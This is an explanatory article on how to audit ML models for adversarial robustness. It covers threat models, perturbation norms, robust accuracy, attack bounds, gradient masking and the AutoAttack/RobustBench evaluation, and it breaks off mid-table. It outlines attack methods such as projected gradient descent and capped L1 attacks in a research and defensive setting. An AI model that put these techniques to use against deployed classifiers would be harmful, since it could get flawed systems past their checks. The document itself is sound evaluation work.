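# Measuring adversarial vulnerability: perturbation budgets, damage per perturbed element and total output damage

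## What does a robustness audit measure?

Machine-learning models can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from inputs they handle well. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on the problem to 2004, when a few careful changes to an email's wording got it past a spam filter and left the message readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks and called the altered inputs "adversarial examples", the name still in use.

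The change to the input is called a perturbation and written δ, so the model receives x + δ instead of the original input x. A perturbation is adversarial if someone chose it to make the model fail. It changes one or more elements of the input. Depending on the data, an element may be a pixel, a sensor reading, a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit) or an edge in a graph. Anyone who reports "three perturbed elements" has to name the unit, because three pixels are a tiny part of a photograph but three tokens can be half a sentence.

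A robustness audit measures how a system's output changes when someone deliberately perturbs its inputs. This is useful even when no attacker is expected, because a deliberate search is more likely than random testing to find a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails.

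### The threat model

Testing whether a model is robust requires first specifying what it should be robust to. A threat model does this by stating assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may replace the whole image can always change the model's answer.

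An attack may aim for any wrong answer or for a specific one. For a malware detector, the error that matters is usually classifying a malicious program as harmless. Flagging a harmless program as malicious may be irrelevant to both the attacker and the audit.

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) further divides black-box attackers by their access to the model. Some see the model's probabilities, some see only the class it predicts, and some never query it and instead build and attack a substitute model, hoping the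 attack also works on the original.

Many audits assume white-box access even where a real attacker would know less. One reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of security engineering that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Another is that white-box access represents the worst case. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) choose it in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* because full access lets the attacker succeed with the smallest perturbations.

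Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make. These audits concern evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model, rather than poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Most threat models for evasion permit only small changes, measured by a norm, a formula that turns a perturbation into a single number. They assume that a small enough change leaves the input's true class the same, so a new answer must be an error. This assumption works fairly well for photographs. Carlini and colleagues point out that the size of the change may not matter for malware, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage and the detector misses it.

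A result holds only under its own threat model. If developers say that their model withstands perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 may be informative, but it refutes their claim only if the perturbation's Euclidean length is also at most 1.5. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for physical systems, warns against directly comparing published success rates across threat models or attack objectives.

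### Four choices in every audit

Whoever designs an audit makes four choices, and each of them can change the result.

- The set of allowed perturbations, S. It might contain every change to at most k pixels, or every black line of a certain width anywhere on a page.
- The policy that picks a perturbation from S. This can be a random draw, a fixed rule, or a search that uses the model's own gradients.
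- The measure of size. One can count the perturbed elements, add up how far their values moved, or compute the footprint, the share of the input that the perturbation covers. The largest perturbation that the audit allows is its budget, written ε for a size and k for a number of elements.
- The measure of harm. For a classifier this is often just right or wrong. For a program that transcribes documents it might be the number of lines lost.

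Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) structure their audit similarly in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, which tests programs that turn page images into structured text. They separate the available perturbations from how they are selected and how their effects are measured. All their selection policies draw from the same set of perturbations, so a difference in damage reflects the selection and not a larger range of options.

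A robustness audit needs separate measures of size and harm because a perturbation's size can be a poor guide to the harm it does. For example, a thin pen line through the row with the amount due on a scanned invoice might cause a parser to drop that row, while a coffee stain in the margin that covers 25 times as many pixels causes no loss. Chen and colleagues use the term "footprint bias" for the mistake of judging the stain to be more serious because it is larger.

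A second stain, twice as large as the first, covers eight rows of small print, all of which disappear. Its absolute damage, the total harm to the output, is eight times that of the pen line. But it changes fifty times as many pixels, so its efficiency, the damage per perturbed pixel, is about a sixth of the line's. Whether the line or the second stain is worse depends on the measure.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

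The word "targeted" has several meanings in this field. In most work on attacks, it describes the attacker's goal. A targeted attack pushes a classifier towards one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Chen and colleagues use "targeting" to mean where and how a policy places a perturbation. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on particular samples or users, and warn in a footnote that the competing usages can cause confusion.

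From here on, a "targeted" policy is one that uses information about the input or the model to choose where or how to perturb. A "random" policy picks at random from the same set of allowed perturbations. An attack that tries to make the model output a chosen wrong class is "class-targeted".

The two properties vary independently. A program that follows the model's gradients towards any error is usually called "untargeted", even though its policy is fully targeted. An attack that repeatedly adds random noise to a picture of a bus until the classifier answers "ostrich" is class-targeted but has a random policy. Some audits aim at a particular class only to guide the search. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) allow such runs in *Adversarial Frontiers* and accept any misclassification they find.

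### Two search problems

Most deliberate attacks on classifiers try to solve one of two problems. Write f for the model, y for the correct label, ‖δ‖ for the size of the perturbation, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The fixed-budget problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the measure more generally, as the maximum loss over any set S of allowed perturbations, averaged over the data. The loss stands in for the error itself because it usually gives a search a slope to follow, which a right-or-wrong score does not. Their main attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within the budget, computes how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, and takes a small step that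 raises the loss. If the step leads outside the budget, the program moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point. It then repeats the process from the new point.

The minimum-norm problem turns the question round and asks how little is enough:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ y

The altered input must also be valid. For example, an image cannot have pixels brighter than white. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem with a chosen target label instead of "any label but y", and measured the size of the change by its Euclidean length. Because they could not solve this problem exactly, they minimized a weighted sum of size and loss, adjusting the weight until the classifier gave the chosen label.

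Let d*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on x. The model can fail on x within a budget ε exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε, so solving the minimum-norm problem also solves the fixed-budget problem for every ε. Conversely, Dong and colleagues run fixed-budget attacks at different values of ε to search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

The minimum-norm problem does not measure the extent of the harm. It looks only for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, and a slightly larger budget may cause much worse errors. It also requires a definition of failure, which is simple for a class label but much less so for a transcribed page, where someone has to decide how many missing lines count as a failure. The fixed-budget problem needs no such threshold, since any numerical measure of harm can replace L.

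### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within that budget:

robust accuracy(ε) = (number of inputs with d*(x) > ε) / (number of inputs)

An input that the model gets wrong without any perturbation has d*(x) = 0. The formula therefore gives ordinary accuracy at ε = 0, and its value never rises as ε increases.

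The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which a particular attack reaches its stated goal within the budget. Authors disagree about which inputs belong in the denominator. For attacks that accept any wrong class, Dong and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by all inputs, so robust accuracy, as estimated with that attack, is one minus the success rate. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack spoils 45 of those. The success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%, by the first definition. It is 55 out of 100, or 55%, by the second, which counts the ten original errors as successes that needed no perturbation. Robust accuracy is 45% in both cases, so subtracting the first success rate from one overstates it as 50%.

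For class-targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues use a narrower measure, the share of all inputs classified as the chosen class. An attack can score low on this measure and still cause errors on nearly every input.

Robust accuracy also gives little information about the inputs that fail. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the example of 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, which allows each pixel to change by up to four of the 255 steps between black and white. The other 10% of inputs may all need the full four steps to fail, or some may fail at one. The paper applies the word "audit" only to the search for inputs that fail at the smallest perturbations, and it treats failures at smaller perturbations as more severe. A robustness curve gives more information by plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget.

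### Why an attack gives only a bound

All these definitions refer to either the worst perturbation in the allowed set or the smallest harmful one. Finding either exactly is usually intractable for neural networks, so people run attacks and report the results instead.

If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.08 that makes the model fail, then d*(x) is at most 0.08, because the attack may have missed a smaller one. If the attack finds no perturbation that makes the model fail, d*(x) could still have any value.

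Consider a model tested on five inputs whose smallest harmful perturbations have sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09. At a budget of 0.05, the first three inputs can fail, so robust accuracy is 40%. A weak attack on the same model might find perturbations of 0.03, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10 for the first four inputs and none for the fifth. Only the first perturbation fits the budget, so the auditor reports a robust accuracy of 80%, even though the model is just as fragile.

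Measuring robustness with attacks can overestimate it but never underestimate it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* for the fixed-budget problem, where any attack gives a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. An estimate of ordinary test accuracy from a random sample may be too high or too low, and a larger sample narrows the error. Running the same attack on more test inputs does not correct its overestimate of robustness.

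A defence can also widen the gap without making the model any safer. Some defences leave the model with gradients that are useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking. A gradient-based attack then fails, but the harmful perturbations still exist, and another kind of search may find them. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good under weak attacks and failed under stronger ones. Scionis and colleagues observe that one cannot tell from robust accuracy alone whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak.

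Carlini and colleagues advise auditors to be suspicious if a search without gradients succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails, if a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or if doubling the number of steps still raises it. They also want the attack designed around the particular defence, since a standard attack with default settings provides little evidence about a model built to resist it. Both Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues run many attacks and keep, for each input, the smallest harmful perturbation that any of them found. This tightens the bound, though a smaller harmful perturbation may still exist.

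A lower bound on the perturbation needed to cause failure requires proof. Formal verification can show that no allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction on a given input. *FocusBranch* (2026), for example, deals with guarantees against any change to at most a set number of pixels. If a verifier proves that an image is safe against changes to any three pixels, and an attack succeeds with seven, the smallest number of changed pixels that can cause failure is between four and seven. Such proofs can take a lot of computation, and they hold only for the inputs checked, not for new ones.

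## What does each norm count as a small perturbation?

The choice of norm determines which perturbations a budget allows. Four norms are in common use. For a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) of an input with d elements, they are:

- L0: the number of elements with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L1: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|
- L2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L-infinity: the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

The perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), for example, has an L0 of 2, an L1 of 0.7, an L2 of 0.5 and an L-infinity of 0.4.

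According to Kotyan and Vargas (2022) in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, a limit on L0 lets an attacker change a few pixels of an image strongly, a limit on L-infinity lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, and limits on L1 and L2 allow a mixture. For example, moving one value by 0.1 and moving a hundred values by 0.01 each both produce a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1, but the second is ten times as large in L1 and a tenth as large in L-infinity.

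Real attacks show the same disagreement. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) ran 12 attack methods in 222 configurations on 100 small photographs and measured the resulting perturbations in all four norms. The perturbation in one image from the JSMA attack measured 3.0 in L1 and 0.18 in L-infinity. In one image from the HopSkipJump attack, it measured 8.3 in L1 and 0.02 in L-infinity. The JSMA perturbation is smaller in L1 but larger in L2 and L-infinity.

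Puccetti and colleagues hoped that attacks with similar measurements would also have similar success rates and be equally easy to detect, so that testers could drop some of them. Even when they added eight measures of image quality to the norms, only a few closely related attacks grouped together. They advise against using these measurements to decide which attacks to drop.

### Why L0 needs a second limit

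L0 counts the elements that a perturbation changes. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation would double a true norm but leaves this count the same. A budget of k elements therefore does not limit how far each one may move. With no other limit, an attacker could change a linear model's output by any amount through a single element. The valid range of pixel values provides a limit for images, but the auditor may have to set one for sensor readings.

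Papers also differ in whether L0 counts pixels or colour values. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, count values, while Kotyan and Vargas count pixels, so a change that Kotyan and Vargas count as ten can count as thirty in *σ-zero*. Puccetti and colleagues define L0 as the number of altered pixels but report figures of up to 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images, so they must be counting values.

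L0 counts a tiny change the same as a large one. The JSMA image mentioned above has an L0 of 3,072, although JSMA is designed to change only a few influential inputs. Its L1 is only 3.0, so the average change is about a quarter of one of the 255 steps between black and white, and most of the changes are probably left over from rounding.

The count is also hard to minimise. It jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an element moves and then stays flat, so it gives a gradient-based search no slope to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

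Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001)

In this approximate count of changed values, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The approximation tends to leave many changes close to zero but not at zero, so the attack also resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the model and lowers it otherwise. Against one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, its median perturbation changed 11 of 3,072 values, compared with 90 for an older attack built around L1.

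### A linear model with five weights

The effect of the norm is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of five inputs, with weights (8, 4, 2, 1, 1). A perturbation changes the output by

8δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄ + δ₅

The table gives the worst case for a budget of 0.1 in three norms.

| Budget | Worst perturbation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
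| L-infinity ≤ 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.6 |
| L2 ≤ 0.1 | (0.086, 0.043, 0.022, 0.011, 0.011) | 0.93 |
| L1 ≤ 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 |

Under L-infinity, the limit applies to each element separately, so the attacker moves all five as far as possible. Under L1, all changes count toward a shared total, and a given amount of change does the most harm on the element with the largest weight. Under L2, the most damaging perturbation is proportional to the weights.

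For L0, suppose the attacker may change k elements by at most 0.1 each. The attacker always does the most damage by changing the elements with the k largest weights, and the largest possible output change is 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for k = 1 to 5. The first figure equals the L1 result and the last equals the L-infinity result. Each extra element adds no more than the one before it, so damage per element falls as k grows.

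A general rule produces the figures in the table. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) defines the dual norm of a weight vector w as the largest value that w · δ can take when δ has size at most 1. With a budget of ε, the worst change in a linear model's output is therefore ε times the dual norm of its weights. The dual of an Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the pairing that *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses to extend its results to other norms. L-infinity and L1 are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. For the five weights this gives:

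- L-infinity budget: the L1 norm of the weights is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 16, and 0.1 × 16 = 1.6.
- L2 budget: the L2 norm of the weights is √86 ≈ 9.27, and 0.1 × 9.27 ≈ 0.93.
- L1 budget: the L-infinity norm of the weights is 8, and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

The proof rests on Hölder's inequality, which for an L-infinity budget takes one line:

w · δ ≤ Σ |wᵢ| |δᵢ| ≤ (largest |δᵢ|) × Σ |wᵢ|

Both sides are equal when every element moves the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign. Swapping w and δ gives the proof for L1.

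The rule also solves the minimum-norm problem for a linear model. To change the output by 0.8, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.8/16 = 0.05 in L-infinity, 0.8/9.27 ≈ 0.086 in L2 or 0.8/8 = 0.1 in L1.

Over a small enough distance, the gradient of a neural network's loss plays the same role as the weights of a linear model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the rule in this form for any differentiable loss. An L-infinity attack therefore steps along the signs of the gradient, and an L2 attack steps along the gradient itself. In one of their minimum-norm attacks, Scionis and colleagues use the dual norm of the gradient to make a first estimate of the smallest harmful budget. The attack then shrinks the budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

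*From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that when a model relies on many weak features, an L-infinity perturbation can push all of them in the wrong direction at once. For example, in a linear model with 3,072 weights of 0.01 each, raising one input from 0 to 1, its full range, changes the output by only 0.01, while raising every input by 8/255 changes it by 0.96.

### Budgets that look alike

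Researchers who attack image classifiers mostly use a few customary budgets. Scionis and colleagues list them for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An L-infinity budget of ε allows an L2 length of up to ε√d and an L1 sum of up to εd, where d is the number of values in the image. The table compares these maximums with the customary L2 and L1 budgets. The ImageNet figures are for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

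| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Customary L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Largest L2 length within it | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Customary L2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest L1 sum within it | 96 | 2,361 |
| Customary L1 budget | 12 | 40 |

On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget allows perturbations with up to 3.5 times the L2 norm that the L2 budget allows, and up to eight times the L1 norm that the L1 budget allows. On ImageNet, the ratios are 2 for L2 and 59 for L1.

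The L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets each permit perturbations that the other two forbid, so robustness under one does not imply robustness under another. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in L2 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. The L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white.

A budget's meaning also depends on the number of values in the input. The L2 budget for ImageNet is six times the one for CIFAR-10, but an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. Spread evenly over the image, the ImageNet budget allows a change of 2.0 steps per value on a 255-step scale, and the CIFAR-10 budget allows 2.3, so the ImageNet budget is slightly stricter. *Robust Linear Regression* makes the same point more generally. If an input has d uncorrelated features of equal variance, its typical length grows with √d, so an L2 perturbation is small only if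 it is small compared with √d.

For L1, the gap between the datasets is much wider. A budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly, is about one step per value, while 40 on ImageNet is about a fifteenth of a step. Pixel values in an ordinary image file change only in whole steps, so an attack cannot spread the ImageNet budget this thinly if the image has to be saved to such a file.

### How far do L1 attacks depend on concentrating the change?

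An L1 budget limits the total change and leaves the attacker free to put most of it on a few values, which is the best use of it in the five-weight model. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, published in October 2026, tested how much of the success of L1 attacks depends on this freedom. They kept the L1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to any single value:

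‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

With c = 1 the cap has no effect, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

In the five-weight model with B = 0.1, a cap of 0.05 per element forces the attacker to split the change between the first two elements. The worst case falls from 0.8 to 0.05 × 8 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.6. If all five weights were equal, the same cap would not reduce the worst case.

Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 attacks on each of six ordinary image classifiers. Their main budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) was 4, a third of the customary CIFAR-10 budget. On ImageNet it was 20, half the customary budget. They tried six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and recorded, for each of the 18 combinations of attack and classifier, the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

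In all 18 cases that cap was 32/255 or tighter, with a median of 8/255. At the recorded caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the typical largest change to a single value fell by a median of 80%. The "effective support" nearly tripled. This is a measure of how many elements share the change:

effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

It equals n when n elements change by the same amount. It is 2.98 for the worst L2 perturbation in the five-weight model, because most of the change is in the first two or three elements.

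A capped perturbation could look more spread out merely because it uses less of the budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, using exactly the same L1 total as the capped perturbation. For one of the attacks on an ImageNet classifier, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770.

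They also checked whether trimming the largest changes from an ordinary attack gives the same result. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, trimming reduced the success rates of two attacks to 47% and 4%, while both reached 92% when they searched within the cap from the start. The spread-out perturbations are therefore different solutions that an attack has to search for. Longer searches raised success by similar amounts with and without the cap, so the attacks still kept about 96% of their success under the cap.

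Each percentage is relative to the attack's own uncapped success rate, which was sometimes low. Against one ImageNet model, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful ones. At the recorded cap of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 67.25% of images, which is 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found.

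Results varied more for classifiers trained on adversarial examples. For two models trained against L-infinity attacks, one attack fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested. Another attack kept at least 95% with a cap of 64/255 on one model and 4/255 on the other. Training against small changes to every pixel may leave a model exposed mainly to concentrated changes, but the difference between the two attacks' results means that the search method also matters.

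A high attack success rate under an L1 budget is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary classifier is especially vulnerable to a few large changes. An auditor concerned about dead pixels or specks of dirt would learn more from testing with an L0 budget.

### Norms and human perception

Norms are a poor guide to whether a perturbed image still looks the same to a person. An early reason for choosing L-infinity was that digital devices do not register changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the choice reasonable but arbitrary, because people also notice how many pixels have changed.

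Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits from different classes. The closest pair in L1 was a 7 and a 9, which were 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 in L2. Noise that changes each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.3 usually leaves the digit readable, yet it has an L1 norm of 235 and an L2 norm of 8.4. An L2 budget large enough to allow this noise would also let an attacker turn the 7 into the 9. L-infinity separates the two changes better, since the noise measures 0.3 and the digits are 0.996 apart. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can perform better on other examples.

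Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Slightly shifting or rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values and produced a perturbation with an L2 norm of at least 15.8, more than thirty times the usual budget. Three online studies with 399 participants showed that images separated by a small norm can still look different.

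Each participant labelled 25 images of one kind: originals, images from an ordinary attack, or images altered to mislead both people and the classifier. The images meant to mislead both stayed within the same limit as the ordinary attack or, for L0, had about as many changed pixels. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

| Limit | Original images | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people |
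|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L0 study, a team member edited the digits by hand and changed about 35 pixels on average. This counts against Kotyan and Vargas's claim that limits on L0 and L-infinity keep an image recognisable, which is their reason for recommending those norms. The claim is more plausible for their own L0 tests, which mostly allow changes to ten pixels or fewer.

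The other two results are less relevant to current practice because they allowed larger perturbations than is now customary for CIFAR-10. The L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the customary budget, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people.

One alternative is a distance designed to match human judgement. SSIM, an older measure, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it has both faults they describe, since it can give similar images a low score and different images a high one. A slightly transformed photograph of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original. A portrait of one actor with another actor's face pasted in scored 0.95, while the original portrait with some noise added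 scored 0.87.

LPIPS, a newer measure, feeds both images to a neural network trained to classify pictures and compares the network's internal activations, weighted to agree with human ratings. It matches human judgement better than SSIM, but adversarial images can fool the network inside it. The German organisation appliedAI tested this by comparing adversarial images with controls, made by adding a perturbation designed for one photograph to another. The two sets looked similar, but LPIPS scored the adversarial images as further from the originals when it used the same network as the attacked classifier. When LPIPS used another network, the difference nearly disappeared for L-infinity attacks but remained for attacks that move brightness between neighbouring pixels. appliedAI concludes that comparisons between attacks still need human surveys.

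This affects how to read a result from Shirian and colleagues, in which one attack's median LPIPS distance on an ImageNet classifier fell by 68% under the cap. They describe this as a lower measured distance and don't claim that people would notice the change less.

Norms have the advantage of being exact. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes them as imperfect models of perception that are useful because they make the threat model mathematically explicit. Two laboratories that measure the L2 length of the same perturbation get the same number, whereas an LPIPS distance depends on the network used to compute it.

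Norms also allow proofs. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) derives guarantees for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1 from guarantees for just two, L1 and L-infinity. The dual-norm rule shows why this can work for a linear model. Suppose that no perturbation within an L1 budget of ε₁ or an L-infinity budget of ε∞ can change the output enough to cause an error. The worst changes within those budgets are ε₁‖w‖∞ and ε∞‖w‖₁. For any weights, ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ × ‖w‖∞, so

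√(ε₁ε∞) × ‖w‖₂ ≤ √(ε₁‖w‖∞ × ε∞‖w‖₁)

The right-hand side is never more than the larger of the two worst changes, and the left-hand side is the worst change for an L2 budget of √(ε₁ε∞). A model that is safe within the L1 and L∞ budgets is therefore also safe within that L2 budget. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞ give an L2 budget of 0.61, which is larger than the usual 0.5. A similar argument for a distance that depends on a neural network's activations would also require proving something about that network.

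A norm budget is therefore a sound basis for claims about a precisely defined set of changes, but showing that people would not notice those changes requires evidence from people.

### Inputs with no natural norm

Norms treat the elements of an input as numbers on a common scale, but sensor readings may not share one. If an input combines a temperature in degrees with a pressure in pascals, an L2 budget of 1 permits a noticeable change in temperature and a negligible one in pressure. Converting the pressure to kilopascals makes the permitted change in pressure a thousand times larger. An auditor can avoid this dependence on units by dividing each reading by its normal variation, but then has to report the scaling with the budget.

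Auditors measure a change to text by counting edits, which are the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. They don't compare tokens' identification numbers because these are labels rather than quantities, so token 501 need not be closer in meaning to token 502 than to token 9,000. The number of edits depends on the unit, since replacing "cat" with "dog" is one edit in words and three in characters. Its significance also depends on the length of the text.

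A few edits to a text can change the correct answer. Adding "not" to "the payment is due" is a single edit, but it reverses the meaning, so a model should change its answer. A text audit therefore also needs to restrict the kind of edit, for example to synonyms, or have people check the altered texts.

For graphs, such as a network of bank accounts linked by payments, auditors usually count the edges that an attacker adds or removes. Software often stores a graph as a table with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Each change to an entry then has size 1, so L0 and L1 are equal, L2 is the square root of the count, and L-infinity is 1 for any number of changes. If connections have no direction, each edge appears twice in the table, so counting changed entries gives twice the number of changed edges. One new edge may matter much more to an account with two connections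 than to one with 2,000, so an auditor may limit the share of each node's edges that can change as well as the total number of changed edges.

Some changes to images are also awkward to describe with a norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) gives stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects as examples of attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically. For a sticker or printed patch, auditors commonly limit the area and let the attacker choose any colours within it. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image. An L0 budget of 400 pixels allows the same patch but also 400 scattered pixels, so a model's true robust accuracy cannot be higher under the L0 budget than under the patch budget.

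Area also needs a stated denominator. A sticker that covers 5% of a road sign covers 5% of it at any distance, but its share of the camera image falls by about three quarters when the camera is twice as far away. On a scanned document, the natural denominator is the whole page, which Chen and colleagues use for their footprint. Shape matters even when the area is fixed. A line one pixel high and 1,000 pixels long may cross an entire row of text, while a square blot of the same area is only about 32 pixels wide and may hide a single word.

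## Does one budget give a reliable ranking of models?

Published rankings of robust image classifiers usually order models by robust accuracy at one budget in one norm. The best known is the public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). It scores CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models at 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, and ImageNet models at 4/255 in L-infinity. These budgets come from earlier work.

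### How RobustBench scores a model

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, with the loss that developers normally use to train classifiers (cross-entropy)
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes
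- Square Attack, a black-box random search

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and robust accuracy counts those left after all four.

AutoAttack became the usual test because researchers kept publishing defences that others soon broke. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame this partly on attacks that need tuning for each model. Ordinary projected gradient descent uses a fixed step size and can miss adversarial perturbations if that size is badly chosen. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best perturbation so far.

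The usual loss can fail too. Suppose a classifier gives its top three classes scores of 10, 8 and 5, and the first is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its answers, but the computed probability of the correct class now rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no slope to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the first and third scores:

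−(10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = −0.4

Scores of 1,000, 800 and 500 give the same result. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack without tuning on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds the worst case.

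RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, doesn't work for every model, so RobustBench accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. It also flags a score as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which can be a sign of gradient masking. In one such case, the developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5% and 30 restarts of Square Attack to 7.4%. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model and lists, next to the AutoAttack score, the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

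*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. There were 186 models on four tracks, none newer than 2024, and the 2024 method MeanSparse led every track.

| Track | Models | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no perturbation | Best ordinary model, no perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
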